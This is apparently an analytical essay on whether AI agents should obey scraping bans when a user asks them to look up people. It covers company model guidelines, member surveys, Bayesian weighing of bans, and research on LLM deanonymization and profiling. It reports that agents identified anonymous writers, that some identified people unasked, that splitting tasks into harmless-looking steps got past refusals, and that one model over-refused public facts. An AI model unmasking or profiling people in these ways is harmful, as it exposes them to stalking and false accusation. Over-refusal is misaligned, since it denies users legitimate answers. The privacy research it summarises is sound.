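These factors separate the four requests reasonably well. Unmasking the critic could do severe and irreversible harm to one person, while the recruiter's list would probably do a little harm to each of 5,000 people. The factor about free availability needs care, because every clue to the critic's identity may be freely available even though the identity itself is not.

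Anthropic also tells Claude never to facilitate "unauthorized data collection or privacy violations", but that rule protects users from the businesses that deploy the model. It doesn't cover strangers whom a user wants to look up.

Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, gives strangers more protection. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the version taking effect on 12 November 2026 prohibits tracking people without consent but still permits journalism and legal research. *Anthropic’ten radikal adım*, a Turkish report in Yeniçağ, says the prohibition covers analysing past data as well as live tracking. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes another clause against "sharing personal information without consent or accessing private data unlawfully". The man's search for his critic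 seems close to breaking these rules, though he could call it legal research.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists five values in the new version, including "Minimize harm" and "Act with care". OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and neither users nor developers can override rules at the highest level, called root. thezvi reports that OpenAI's description of the root level now emphasises "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". A sympathetic story from the user should therefore not persuade the model to reveal somebody else's private information.

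Much depends on what counts as private. In its 2025 privacy statement, OpenAI said it trains its models to refuse some requests for sensitive details about people, "even if publicly available". This contradicts Clearview's defence that anyone may use a picture that anyone can see. But OpenAI limits the rule to "certain" information and doesn't say which. The closest the statement comes to an example is its description of a training-data filter, which is meant to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details.

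One of the new Model Spec's examples applies contextual integrity almost exactly, although the information comes from the user rather than a website. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user whose friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. When ChatGPT writes the invitation to Leo's birthday, it should suggest ramen and mini-golf without telling the other guests about his sobriety, even though Leo isn't the user and has given no instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI included principles on following relevant social norms.

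Other parts of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) protect strangers less. Its red lines, which thezvi reports are unchanged, rule out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance. They also include a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", but that phrase more naturally describes people who use AI than people somebody looks up with it. According to thezvi, the rule that an agent should limit its side effects moved from the root level to the user level in October, so a user can explicitly override it.

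None of this guidance deals with scraping bans directly. Anthropic does not mention websites' terms or robots.txt in the constitution's sections on helpfulness and avoiding harm, and none of the Model Spec changes that Infobae lists concerns them. OpenAI wrote in its privacy statement that it takes steps to exclude "access restricted" sources, but it was describing how it collects training data. The companies state their positions on robots.txt in the information they give site owners about their bots, not in this guidance on how a model should treat people.

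Under the 2025 Model Spec, a scraping ban posted on a web page would have had no authority by default, because OpenAI put tool outputs, including those from a model's browser, in a category called "No Authority". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception from October 2025: relevant tool outputs may have implicit authority "when this aligns with user intent and avoids unintended side effects". A ban that stops the user's task will seldom align with her intent, so the exception will seldom apply to it.

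An example in the new version suggests one limit on how an agent may get past a company's rule. Clubic describes a user who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, though the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family and must admit it has failed. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't pretend to be a human visitor to get past a check meant for software, even when it has good reason to think its visit would hurt nobody.

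These documents describe the companies' aims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Between obeying a ban and ignoring it

An agent that weighs people's interests has options besides stopping or carrying on. Anthropic counts it as a fault if its model fails to consider alternatives to outright refusal. An agent that encounters a scraping ban has at least six alternatives.

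An agent should ask what the user wants the information for, because the answer may reveal an easier way to help. A recruiter who asks for 5,000 profiles may need to fill three jobs, and a man who wants his critic's name may mainly want the post taken down. But questions take the user's time, and Anthropic warns against asking more of them than a simple task needs. The woman with a date on Thursday has already given her reason, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it.

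The agent opens one page, answers the question and saves no copy. This suits the date check and avoids keeping a record after the person it describes has deleted the original. The agent can promise this only for its own notes, since its developer may keep logs.

The patient wants to know about side effects, so the agent can drop account names as it reads and avoid quotations that a search engine could trace. It should tell her it has done so, because she may want to know why the summary has no links, and because Anthropic objects to a model giving people a watered-down version of what they asked for without saying so.

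Each of them can use an official channel. The recruiter can search inside the platform's own hiring product, the patient can ask the forum's owner for permission, and the man can report the post or go to court. A paid licence may also oblige the buyer to delete data, an obligation that doesn't come with a scraped copy.

Contacting the person concerned is the only course that gives an exposed person a say. The woman could ask her date for a short video call, and she would also learn more from it than from his profile. The recruiter could write to twenty promising candidates and let them decide whether to send their details. But contact is sometimes dangerous. If the woman suspects that her date has a history of violence, the agent should not suggest telling him that she is checking.

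Claude should decline, and here it should usually say why, because the user may be able to correct a mistake. For example, if the "anonymous" account is his own and he has simply lost access to it, he is asking for something quite different. Anthropic lets Claude keep its reasons to itself if that seems wise, as long as it is open about not helping.

### Would a fixed rule be safer?

All of this depends on the agent's judgment, and a serious objection is that its judgment isn't good enough. The agent sees a few sentences from somebody it can't identify, and it won't learn what that person does with the answer. A man whose former partner has moved away to escape him can copy the woman's request, changing only the names, and say that they are meeting on Thursday.

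False stories are a bigger problem for software than for a human assistant. A private detective who believes one makes a single mistake, but a wording that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade many others, and people share wordings that work. A fixed rule to obey scraping bans avoids this problem because the agent's decision doesn't depend on the user's story. The rule is also predictable, so a forum's owner can tell her members what to expect.

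Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but its reasons for making exceptions support the objection. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of rules would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Exposing a person in hiding could meet all three conditions. OpenAI relies more on rules, and thezvi thinks the October revision may have widened this difference.

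The best reply starts from a method that Anthropic recommends for requests a model can't verify. The model imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the response that works best across all of them, so it doesn't have to find out whether this particular user is lying.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent for the name behind an anonymous account that criticised them. Of these, 950 would do nothing worse than write an angry letter, but the other 50 might get the account's owner fired or turn up at the owner's house. The agent can't tell which users are which, so declining every request is the better policy. The 950 lose fairly little, since they can still reply, report the post or see a lawyer, while the people exposed to the other 50 can't become anonymous again.

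Now suppose 1,000 people ask an agent whether a named man's public profile matches what he told them. Some of them are lying about why they want to know. But they already have his name, and confirming only his job and photograph gives them almost nothing they couldn't get in two minutes. Many of the others may be safer because of the check. The agent can go ahead, as long as it doesn't volunteer where he lives.

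These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The conclusion about the critic holds across a wide range of proportions because the harm is much greater than the inconvenience. The conclusion about the date check depends more on the exact numbers. If the man's profile shows which gym he goes to on Tuesdays, even a single page could help a stalker, so the agent should answer only the question she asked.

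The method also leads back to rules, which concedes something to the objection. An agent could follow a fixed rule against unmasking anonymous people for private users, and another against compiling contact details in bulk. A user couldn't get around either rule by lying. The objection is a good reason to have firm rules, but not to base them on whether the platform has a ban. An agent that obeys every ban is hard to deceive, but it will still unmask the critic if he wrote on a blog with no ban, and it will refuse the patient's request even though her summary identifies nobody.

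The objection is strongest for requests that fall between the clear cases. If a site has a ban and the agent can't tell whether a search would hurt somebody, it should defer to the ban. The ban is at least some evidence that the search would do harm, and a mistaken refusal is usually less harmful than a mistaken search. A supporter of the third position can accept this without giving the ban any authority, just as the visitor who can't see through the window trusts the note.

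### Verdicts on the four requests

In the date check, the agent should go ahead despite the ban. It should open the one profile, check whether the name, job and photographs fit, and keep no copy. It should ignore the friends and relatives in the pictures. If the site asks it to prove that it is human, it should stop and let the woman open the page. A follow-up question about the man's home address would be a new request, and the case for fulfilling it would be much weaker.

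The agent should decline to compile the recruiter's list, even if the network had no ban. Members of a professional network expect recruiters to read their profiles, so the job histories alone are a minor concern. The main problem is the 5,000 phone numbers and email addresses, because a spreadsheet of them can be sold, leaked or kept after people change their minds about sharing them. The agent should offer to find a few dozen suitable candidates through the platform's own tools and draft a message the candidates are free to ignore.

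The agent should decline to identify the anonymous critic, whichever site the critic used. It can offer to help the man who asked draft a public reply, report the post or prepare a summary for a defamation lawyer. It shouldn't offer a shortlist of likely names as a compromise, since that could expose the critic and several uninvolved people.

On the support forum, the agent should usually read the posts, slowly enough not to burden the server, and give the patient a summary without names or traceable quotations. If the owner has explained that members write on the understanding that outside software won't access the forum, the agent should ask the owner first. If the patient needs an answer tonight and the owner hasn't replied, the agent can direct the patient to the drug's official leaflet or a pharmacist, and suggest which forum threads to read herself.

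## How much a ban tells an agent about what members want

The three positions differ first on what a scraping ban reveals about members' wishes. Even someone who treats a ban only as evidence of those wishes needs to know how strong the evidence is. Researchers have mostly asked members how they feel about scientists and companies collecting their posts.

### What members say when somebody asks

In July 2016, two American academics surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But when it came to their own tweets, many wanted to be asked more than they wanted to refuse. If a university researcher asked to use one, 53% would agree and only 14% would refuse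 outright. 29% would opt out of all academic research if they could.

Respondents' discomfort depended heavily on how their tweets were used. About 27% were uncomfortable with researchers using one of their tweets, and 49% with researchers using their whole history. If a paper quoted them by username, 56% would be uncomfortable, compared with 26% if the quotation was anonymous. Only 21% were uncomfortable with their tweet being one of millions in a study, but 47% were if it was one of a few dozen. Regulators worry most about volume, but these respondents were more uncomfortable with close attention to them as individuals, which is what an agent gives when it looks up one person.

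The Twitter users surveyed were also less bothered by a computer program analysing their tweets (17%) than by a human reading them (37%). A survey of Facebook members three years later found no such difference.

Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak tested these details more systematically in *When research is the context*. In September 2020 they surveyed 1,212 Americans who used dating apps, Instagram or Reddit, and asked each of them to rate how appropriate and how concerning 35 short scenarios were, on scales from 0 to 100. The scenarios differed in who collected the data, what they collected, why, and whether they told the people it was about.

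On Reddit, data collection scored an average of 60 for appropriateness when psychologists did it and 51 when law enforcement did. It scored 63 when the purpose was to combat online harassment and 49 when it was to predict people's sexuality. Members were less happy about someone collecting their full comment history than about someone collecting posts from a throwaway account, even though people often use those accounts for sensitive subjects. The anonymous critic also has reason to worry about his full history, because the agent would look there for his town and workplace.

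Consent mattered more than any other factor on all three platforms. Asking people beforehand, rather than never telling them, raised the appropriateness score by about 11 points on Reddit, 5 on Instagram and 4 on dating apps. These effects are modest, and consent didn't remove people's worries. On dating apps, the average concern score was still 69 when the researchers had asked first.

People respond more negatively when asked about AI. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 7% wanted the company to train AI on their data. The privacy group noyb commissioned the survey while considering a class action against Meta. The respondents who didn't want the training were also not necessarily refusing it, since some may not have cared either way.

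YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports an April poll of Americans about a use of AI closer to what Clearview does. Of those asked, 77% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to identify private individuals in images without their consent, and 7% said they should. Almost as many, 76%, opposed letting the tools give instructions for making weapons. The question was about what the law or the companies should permit in general, so it doesn't show how many people would mind if a date checked that their photograph was really of them.

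*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the agent's situation. The researchers asked 60 people to imagine a stranger using AI to find out about somebody, and to rate how invasive the results were. Participants were least troubled by facts that a page states outright, such as an email address. They minded more if the AI inferred something from the context, and most if it combined information from several sites into a profile. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to a severe one.

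These people disagreed about looking someone up but broadly agreed about the resulting profile. A scraping ban forbids the lookup, so it applies equally to a woman who wants to confirm a job title and a man who wants to unmask his critic, although people would probably feel very differently about the two results.

This evidence has three large gaps. Apart from Chen and colleagues' small study, none of the surveys asked about a private person using software to look somebody up, and none asked people who appear on a site without having an account. None compared the members of sites that ban scraping with the members of sites that don't. That comparison would show directly how much a ban reveals about what members want. Without it, an agent can only reason about how often each kind of ban would appear.

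### Common bans and rare ones

A ban is good evidence that members object to scraping only if bans are much more common on sites where members object than on sites where they don't. If many sites ban scraping even though their members don't object, a ban is poor evidence of an objection, even if every site whose members do object has one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. In its odds form, it is:

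odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears if the claim is true, divided by how often it appears if the claim is false. Here the claim is that most members of a site would object to what the agent is about to do. Suppose the agent starts from even odds (1 to 1). This table uses invented percentages to show how the rule works.

| What the agent finds | Sites where members object | Sites where they don't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that members object |
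|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic ban on automated access | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A notice forbidding any collection from a patients' group | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| No ban at all | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |

Suppose there are 100 sites where members object to scraping and 100 where they don't. The generic ban appears on 95 of the first group and 90 of the second, so members object on 95 of the 185 sites that have it, or 51%. That is barely more than the 50% an agent would have assumed without seeing the ban. The specific notice appears on 30 sites in the first group and 3 in the second, so if the agent finds one, there is a 91% chance that members object.

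A generic scraping ban is weak evidence of what members want because platforms have many reasons to adopt one besides protecting members, such as server costs, data sales or a lawyer's standard template. An owner who cares about her members and one who never thinks about them may both paste the same clause into their terms, and an agent can't tell from the clause which owner wrote it.

The absence of a ban is more informative than a generic ban because it is rarer. In this example, it halves the odds that most members object, leaving a one-in-three chance that they do. That is still far from consent, which fits the European regulators' view that a missing robots.txt file is not consent.

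Several generic bans are not much better evidence than one. A site may forbid scraping in its terms, in robots.txt and with a CAPTCHA, but the same company set up all three, often for the same reason. Even if the agent wrongly treated the three as independent, each with a ratio of 1.06, it would only reach 54%.

These results depend on assumed rates, and nobody has measured the real ones. If only 60% of sites with unconcerned members had a generic ban, finding one would raise the chance of objection to 61%. That might be realistic for small forums and personal blogs, where a ban is more of a deliberate choice. The chance is probably closer to 51% on the big social networks, since nearly all of them have a ban.

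What an agent knows about a request is often better evidence of whether someone would object than a site's ban is. An agent asked to unmask the critic might start out 95% sure that he objects, since he chose not to give his name. If his blog had no ban, the same calculation would lower that only to 90%. For the date check, an agent might start from a 20% chance that the man would mind, and a generic ban would raise it to 21%.

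### What makes a ban specific

A ban gives the agent more to go on if it does at least one of these:

- names a particular use that it forbids
- gives a reason that concerns the members
- covers a sensitive group, such as patients or people who have left a violent partner
- comes with a setting that the member chose

Xiao (2021) notes in *Bad Bots* that Twitter had barred developers from using its data for facial recognition since 2018. A company that only wanted to charge for its data would have had little reason to single out faces, so this rule is better evidence of what members would dislike than a clause against all automation is. Xiao also argues that people came to Twitter expecting the rule to hold.

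That second claim is harder to accept, because members often don't know a platform's rules. In the 2016 survey, 43% of respondents thought researchers were not allowed to use tweets without permission. About a quarter of those who explained why said Twitter's terms forbade it, but the company's policy told members that academics might use their tweets. Even a direct announcement can go unnoticed. In Germany, only about 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's in-app notification about AI training, according to noyb. A specific ban can therefore be good evidence of what members would want if asked, without showing that they were relying on it.

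A specific ban is also narrow. Twitter's rule on faces is a strong reason not to run a member's photograph through a face search, but it has no bearing on whether an agent may read his job title. Similarly, a notice against AI training doesn't directly cover the patient's agent, which is summarising side effects and not training a model, although the people who wrote the notice may have disliked AI more broadly. The agent should look at the reason they gave, if any. "Our members write about their children's illnesses" would apply to the patient's summary much more than "we do not license our content for machine learning".

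Specific notices are informative partly because few sites have written one, and that could change. A site that sells its members' posts can easily copy a paragraph about protecting its community. If the notice in the table appeared on 15% of sites with unconcerned members instead of 3%, the ratio would drop from 10 to 2 and the chance of objection from 91% to 67%. An agent would then have to check whether the site acts on its notice, for example by refusing to sell the same posts.

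### Signals that members set themselves

A setting that each member controls avoids much of this guesswork. Two smaller social networks have worked on such signals.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone read its public posts in bulk. In November 2024, a machine learning specialist published a dataset of a million of these posts, then took it down after many members complained. The lack of a ban clearly had not meant that they agreed. In March 2025, Bluesky published a draft called *User Intents for Data Reuse*, which would let members allow or refuse four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, web archives, and bridging (copying posts to other social networks). Software would be able to read each member's choices in their public account data.

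The draft was a proposal, so members could not yet set these preferences when it came out. Compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt. None of the four categories clearly fits an agent that opens one profile to answer a question. A member who refused generative AI might well think she had refused the agent too, while its developer might reply that the agent wasn't training on her posts.

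Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has had working controls for longer. Since September 2023, members have been able to let other people find their public posts through Mastodon's own search, a setting that is off by default. They can also use a separate setting to ask outside search engines not to list their profiles. But both settings deal with whether people can find a member's posts or profile, and a member who limits that may still be happy for people who already have a link to read her posts.

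Defaults also limit what an agent can learn from these settings, because a setting that a member left alone is much less informative than one they changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of members who object to automated reading have left Mastodon's search setting off, along with 85% of those who don't object. If the agent starts from even odds that a member objects, finding the setting off raises the chance only to 54%, because most people never change it. Finding it on lowers the chance to 12%.

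Even when members choose a setting themselves, their motives can be unclear, as they were with LinkedIn's Do Not Broadcast setting. A good signal would come from asking members about the use itself, in words that both they and the agent understand.

The largest platforms offer less than this. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, reports that Reddit prohibits unauthorised scraping but gives members no way to opt out of AI training by the companies it licenses data to. Members of Facebook and Instagram in Germany can object to Meta's AI training, but an objection works only for future training, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). Objections also go to Meta privately, so an agent can't tell from a member's profile whether that member has objected.

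### Whether such signals would settle the dispute

If a member had personally refused the use an agent was considering, people holding any of the three positions would give her refusal a lot of weight. Those who defer to bans would have a refusal from the member herself, critics of the platforms could no longer call it the company's commercial preference, and those who weigh interests directly would have strong evidence of what she wants. They would still disagree about some exceptions. For example, a woman who wants to know whether her date has boasted online about hitting a former partner would have a good reason to look, even if he had refused every kind of reuse.

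Permission is harder to rely on. A member who allows AI tools to reuse her posts was probably thinking of chatbots answering questions about gardening, not of a former colleague piecing together where she lives. The anonymous critic might tick "allow" in every category because he wants his criticism to spread, but that wouldn't mean he had agreed to let anyone work out his name.

Most members would also stay silent, judging by how few people read the rules they already have. An agent could treat silence as refusal, which would protect people who never open their settings but stop the agent from reading nearly everything. Or it could fall back on the kind of evidence it has now: the sensitivity of the information, what the user wants it for, and surveys of people in roughly similar situations. The second option seems better for ordinary requests, though it means members' signals would reduce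 the need for judgment, not remove it.

Profile settings would do least for people who have no account. The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) pointed out that Meta's AI training might affect people who had never joined any of its services, because the company also buys data from other firms. Meta offered these people only the chance to object afterwards, when it might already have used their data. Settings also wouldn't help wedding guests who appear in someone else's photograph but have no profile of their own.

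The surveys also leave out the people members post about. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, Instagram users were more concerned about researchers collecting their family photographs than their hashtags, but nobody surveyed their families. An agent should therefore treat a member's permission as covering only what she shared about herself. A mother's permission, for example, would not cover what she wrote about her son on a support forum.

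## Whether one person's agent can do the harm of a mass scraper

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs, and the Facebook leak of 2021 contained 533 million records. An agent working for one person may open five pages. People who want agents to give less weight to scraping bans emphasize this difference. They argue that platforms ban scraping to stop bulk collection, and that applying the ban to a handful of page views protects nobody.

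Page counts are a good measure of some harms but not others. A company that stores data about thousands of people creates a database that can leak, pass to a new owner or be used for a purpose its owner never planned. One person's agent seldom creates such a database. But a profile of a single woman can help a stalker or a fraudster. And if thousands of users each look up one stranger, together they remove the obscurity that protected people when looking someone up took effort, even though no single visit does this and no user has collected much.

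Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how much an agent can find out about one person. Some gave the agent anonymous writing and asked it to identify the writer, while others gave it a name or an account and asked what else it could find about that person.

### Naming an anonymous writer

The danger to the anonymous critic is that an agent could keep searching until it identifies him. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify people from their posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the agent's answers. They summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person.

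The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 and gave no name in nearly all the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers estimate that the agent did in minutes what might take a dedicated investigator hours. They describe the agent only in general terms and have not released their code, to prevent misuse.

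These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were not hiding, and they probably say more about themselves than the critic does. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had no answer key this time and judged the matches by hand, so these counts are uncertain.

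People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and his co-authors split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves, using GPT-5.2 for the final comparison. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3% of the users whose halves had one film in common and 48% of those whose halves had ten or more. A critic who opened an account to post one complaint is therefore much safer than one who has discussed cycling on the same account for five years.

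The researchers also started with known people and looked for their anonymous accounts, as a stalker might. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. Their system found the right account for 45% of the people, and 99% of its matches were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. This attack needs a large collection of accounts, so a platform that stops bulk copying makes it harder. The agent that searched the open web for the 338 users needed no such collection.

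Lermen and colleagues argue that AI models have made it easy to find the clues a skilled investigator would find, so the effort of searching no longer protects people who write under made-up names. They don't claim that the models notice things such an investigator would miss.

Wrong names are part of the harm. If the Hacker News rates held over 10,000 requests, agents would name about 6,700 people correctly and accuse about 740 people of writing something they hadn't. Truly anonymous writers would be harder to find. If agents named only 2,000 of them correctly and still made 740 mistakes, more than a quarter of the names would be wrong, and a user who is already angry may not check whether the name is right.

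*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), the most recent test, used 822 artificial interviews, each based on the public details of a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight model Kimi K3. The five best combinations named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews and took, on average, between 41 seconds and just over four minutes. Everyone in the sample had described themselves online, so the results can't show how often an agent would identify an ordinary member of the public.

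Three of the models still named 15 to 28% of the people without web access, using what they had learned in training. A scraping ban can't prevent this, because the agent doesn't visit any site. An agent could obey every ban and still tell the man who his critic is, though it would presumably succeed much less often if the critic had little public presence.

Agents often fail to identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names removed, and it identified one person, who belonged to the researchers' own group of at most 12 possible users. The agent did better with 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, in which people had repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The researchers could confirm ten identifications. They had chosen both sets for their personal detail,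 so neither result shows how often an agent would identify ordinary users.

### Profiling someone from a name or an account

The woman with a date on Thursday already knows his name. The profiling experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best guide to what her agent would find if she asked it for everything it could learn about him. The researchers recruited 30 computer scientists and gave their profiling system only each person's name and main affiliation. They checked by hand every fact it produced and compared the results with those of human experts.

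| Who searched | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | Not applicable |
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| System using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| System using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |

The researchers' headline claim of over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 combines different runs. The cost of under $3 is for Gemini, which took longer than the human experts, while GPT-4o was the fast and accurate one. Both models still found several times as many correct facts as the experts did. The experts made no mistakes, though, and a profile of 96 facts at 93% accuracy contains about seven false ones. If one of the seven is the marriage of another man with the same name, the woman may cancel a date for no reason.

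The Gemini version drew on an average of only 13 web addresses per person. This seriously weakens the argument from small scale, because a person could easily open 13 pages in an afternoon without any platform noticing.

Computer scientists are unusually easy to trace through papers and staff pages, so the researchers repeated the experiment using GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The system found an average of 68 facts in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, none of them sensitive by itself, the system inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth.

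Thirty people is a small sample, and about half of all the participants were scholars. The researchers had also built their system specifically for profiling. An ordinary version of GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning found about nine facts per person, 92% of them correct. Nine facts may be enough to answer the woman, in which case her agent doesn't need to be able to compile a 96-fact profile. Its developer has some choice over whether to give it that ability.

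An agent can also guess an account owner's personal details from a username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 only the username of an X account and asked for the owner's age group, gender, social class and politics. They compared the answers with what the owners of 1,384 accounts had said about themselves in a 2018 survey. Both models were right more than half the time on every question, except o3 on politics.

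These scores are less impressive than they sound. The researchers compared them with random guessing, but they had merged several middle categories of class and politics, and their adult age group ran from 25 to 64. A program that always answered "middle class" and "adult" might also have scored well over 50%. The researchers also created 48 artificial accounts to test what the models relied on, but X suspended 21 of them. The models still answered questions about suspended accounts, which showed little more than a name and a picture. A user could easily mistake such a guess for a fact the agent had found.

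All of these results may be out of date. None of the experiments includes results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the newest Claude model they name is Claude 4.5. Newer models will probably be better at searching. On a sample of 143 of the artificial interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named the right person in 42%, while GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, from July 2026, did so in 95%. Part of that gap may be because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small, cheap model and because the sample left out every interview on which all the models had failed. The newest models may also refuse more often, which would matter as much as how well they search.

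### When agents decline

The critic would be safest if the agent recognised the request and declined it. Ko and colleagues tested how the stated purpose affects this by giving models the same data with three different requests. Each test had two tables of ten invented people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. One request was an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another told the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third told it to find one particular customer. The table shows how often each model identified the person, over 60 tests per request.

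| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Openly stating that the purpose was to identify someone mostly made the models more helpful, when it should have made them more careful. GPT-5 rarely identified anyone while answering a business question, but it usually did when asked to. Claude 4.5 identified the person in most tests even when answering the business question didn't require it. An agent may therefore identify someone even when its user has an innocent purpose.

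Explicit refusals were rare, and no model refused the business question. Claude 4.5 refused at most 10% of any group of requests to identify someone. GPT-5's highest refusal rate was a quarter, for requests to find a particular customer from times and places. The researchers suspect that combining a named target with locations looks more like surveillance than combining one with shopping habits. The experiment is a better test of willingness than of skill, because the tables were so small and the models didn't have to search the web.

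How a product presents a task can matter more than which model it uses. In the profiling experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests when the researchers used it as a ready-made research agent, but only about one in 30 when their own system gave it the work in smaller steps. Several other models often refused when they had no web access and never refused when they had it. Doubao 1.5 Pro, for example, refused 70% of requests without web access, when it could have revealed least, and none with it. Some of those refusals may have been responses saying it lacked the information.

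Alizadeh and colleagues saw no refusals from the three browsing models they tested (GPT-4o, o3 and a version of Llama 3). Lermen and his co-authors are pessimistic about relying on refusals, because someone can split the work of identifying a person into tasks that each look harmless, such as summarising a text.

A developer can also tell a model in advance not to identify people. In the experiment with the two tables, this instruction cut GPT-5's success rate from 85% to 2% and Claude 4.5's from 98% to 3% when the user named a customer to find. Claude 4.5 also completed the legitimate part of those tasks only 45% of the time, down from 99%. With the business question, its completion rate fell only from 97% to 92%, while its rate of unrequested identifications fell from 77% to 7%. The patient would therefore lose little from such an instruction if her agent was only counting side effects.

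Wen and Li found a weaker effect. Across their sample of 143 interviews, a privacy instruction reduced the average success rate from 75% to 22%. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting named nobody, but Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 of the 143. In 37% of the cases where an agent gave no name, it had already found the right one during its search. In 58% of those cases, it described the person's job, institution or other distinctive details, and a user could often finish the search from there.

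In the profiling experiment, a similar instruction did almost nothing. Only GPT-4o blocked any steps, and it blocked 7% of one kind. The researchers also tried hiding text on a web page to confuse or mislead the agent, a defence that a worried person could use. It worked at most 0.23% of the time. They say the instruction failed because each step looked like a routine task instead of a request to profile somebody, which is the same reason Lermen and his co-authors give for their pessimism about refusals.

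Models also refuse when they shouldn't. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on search agents that work with images, reports that GPT-5 declined questions such as where a researcher works, even when the answer was a well-known public fact. On some tests it scored lower than much smaller models because each refusal counted as a wrong answer. An agent is cautious about the wrong things if it won't tell the woman whether a dentist works at the practice he named but will summarise everything his relatives have posted.

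### Ten thousand lookups at $3

A price of about $3 a person makes it possible to compare a bulk collector with a crowd of ordinary users:

10,000 lookups × $3 = $30,000

The total cost is the same whether one buyer pays it all or 10,000 users pay $3 each. The agents open the same number of pages either way. If each user asks about a different person, they expose the same 10,000 people, but what happens to those people afterwards is quite different.

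The single buyer ends up with a database. If he sells copies to 100 clients, his cost per client is $300, or three cents a profile, so the next person to look somebody up pays very little. The database also keeps details people have since taken down, such as an old phone number, and one leak exposes everyone in it.

When 10,000 separate users each hold one profile, a leak from one user's computer exposes one person. A new lookup won't find a number that someone has already removed, unless another site has copied it. The argument from small scale is right on these points, because the 10,000 users do less harm than the buyer.

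But the buyer may never read most of his 10,000 profiles, while every user in the crowd chose a particular person and will read the answer. Most will have ordinary reasons, such as checking on a date, a new landlord or a builder who wants a deposit. If one user in a hundred means harm, 100 people have been singled out by someone who wants to harm them. That rate is hypothetical, but even a much lower one would put several people in danger.

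The price also deters mass scraping far more than a single lookup, since almost anyone can spend $3 to satisfy their curiosity but few can spend $30,000. Before agents, profiling 10,000 people at the experts' rate of 18 minutes each would have taken about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Only an organisation would have taken that on. One profile took only 18 minutes, so agents have made much less difference to someone who wants ordinary facts about a named person than to someone who wants to identify an anonymous writer, which used to take hours of skilled work.

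Suppose 200 people have wondered who runs a particular anonymous account. If finding out takes an evening and some skill, perhaps one of them tries, but perhaps 40 would if it took four minutes and $3. These numbers are also invented, but the writer loses his anonymity if just one person succeeds and posts his name, because the others can then read it for free.

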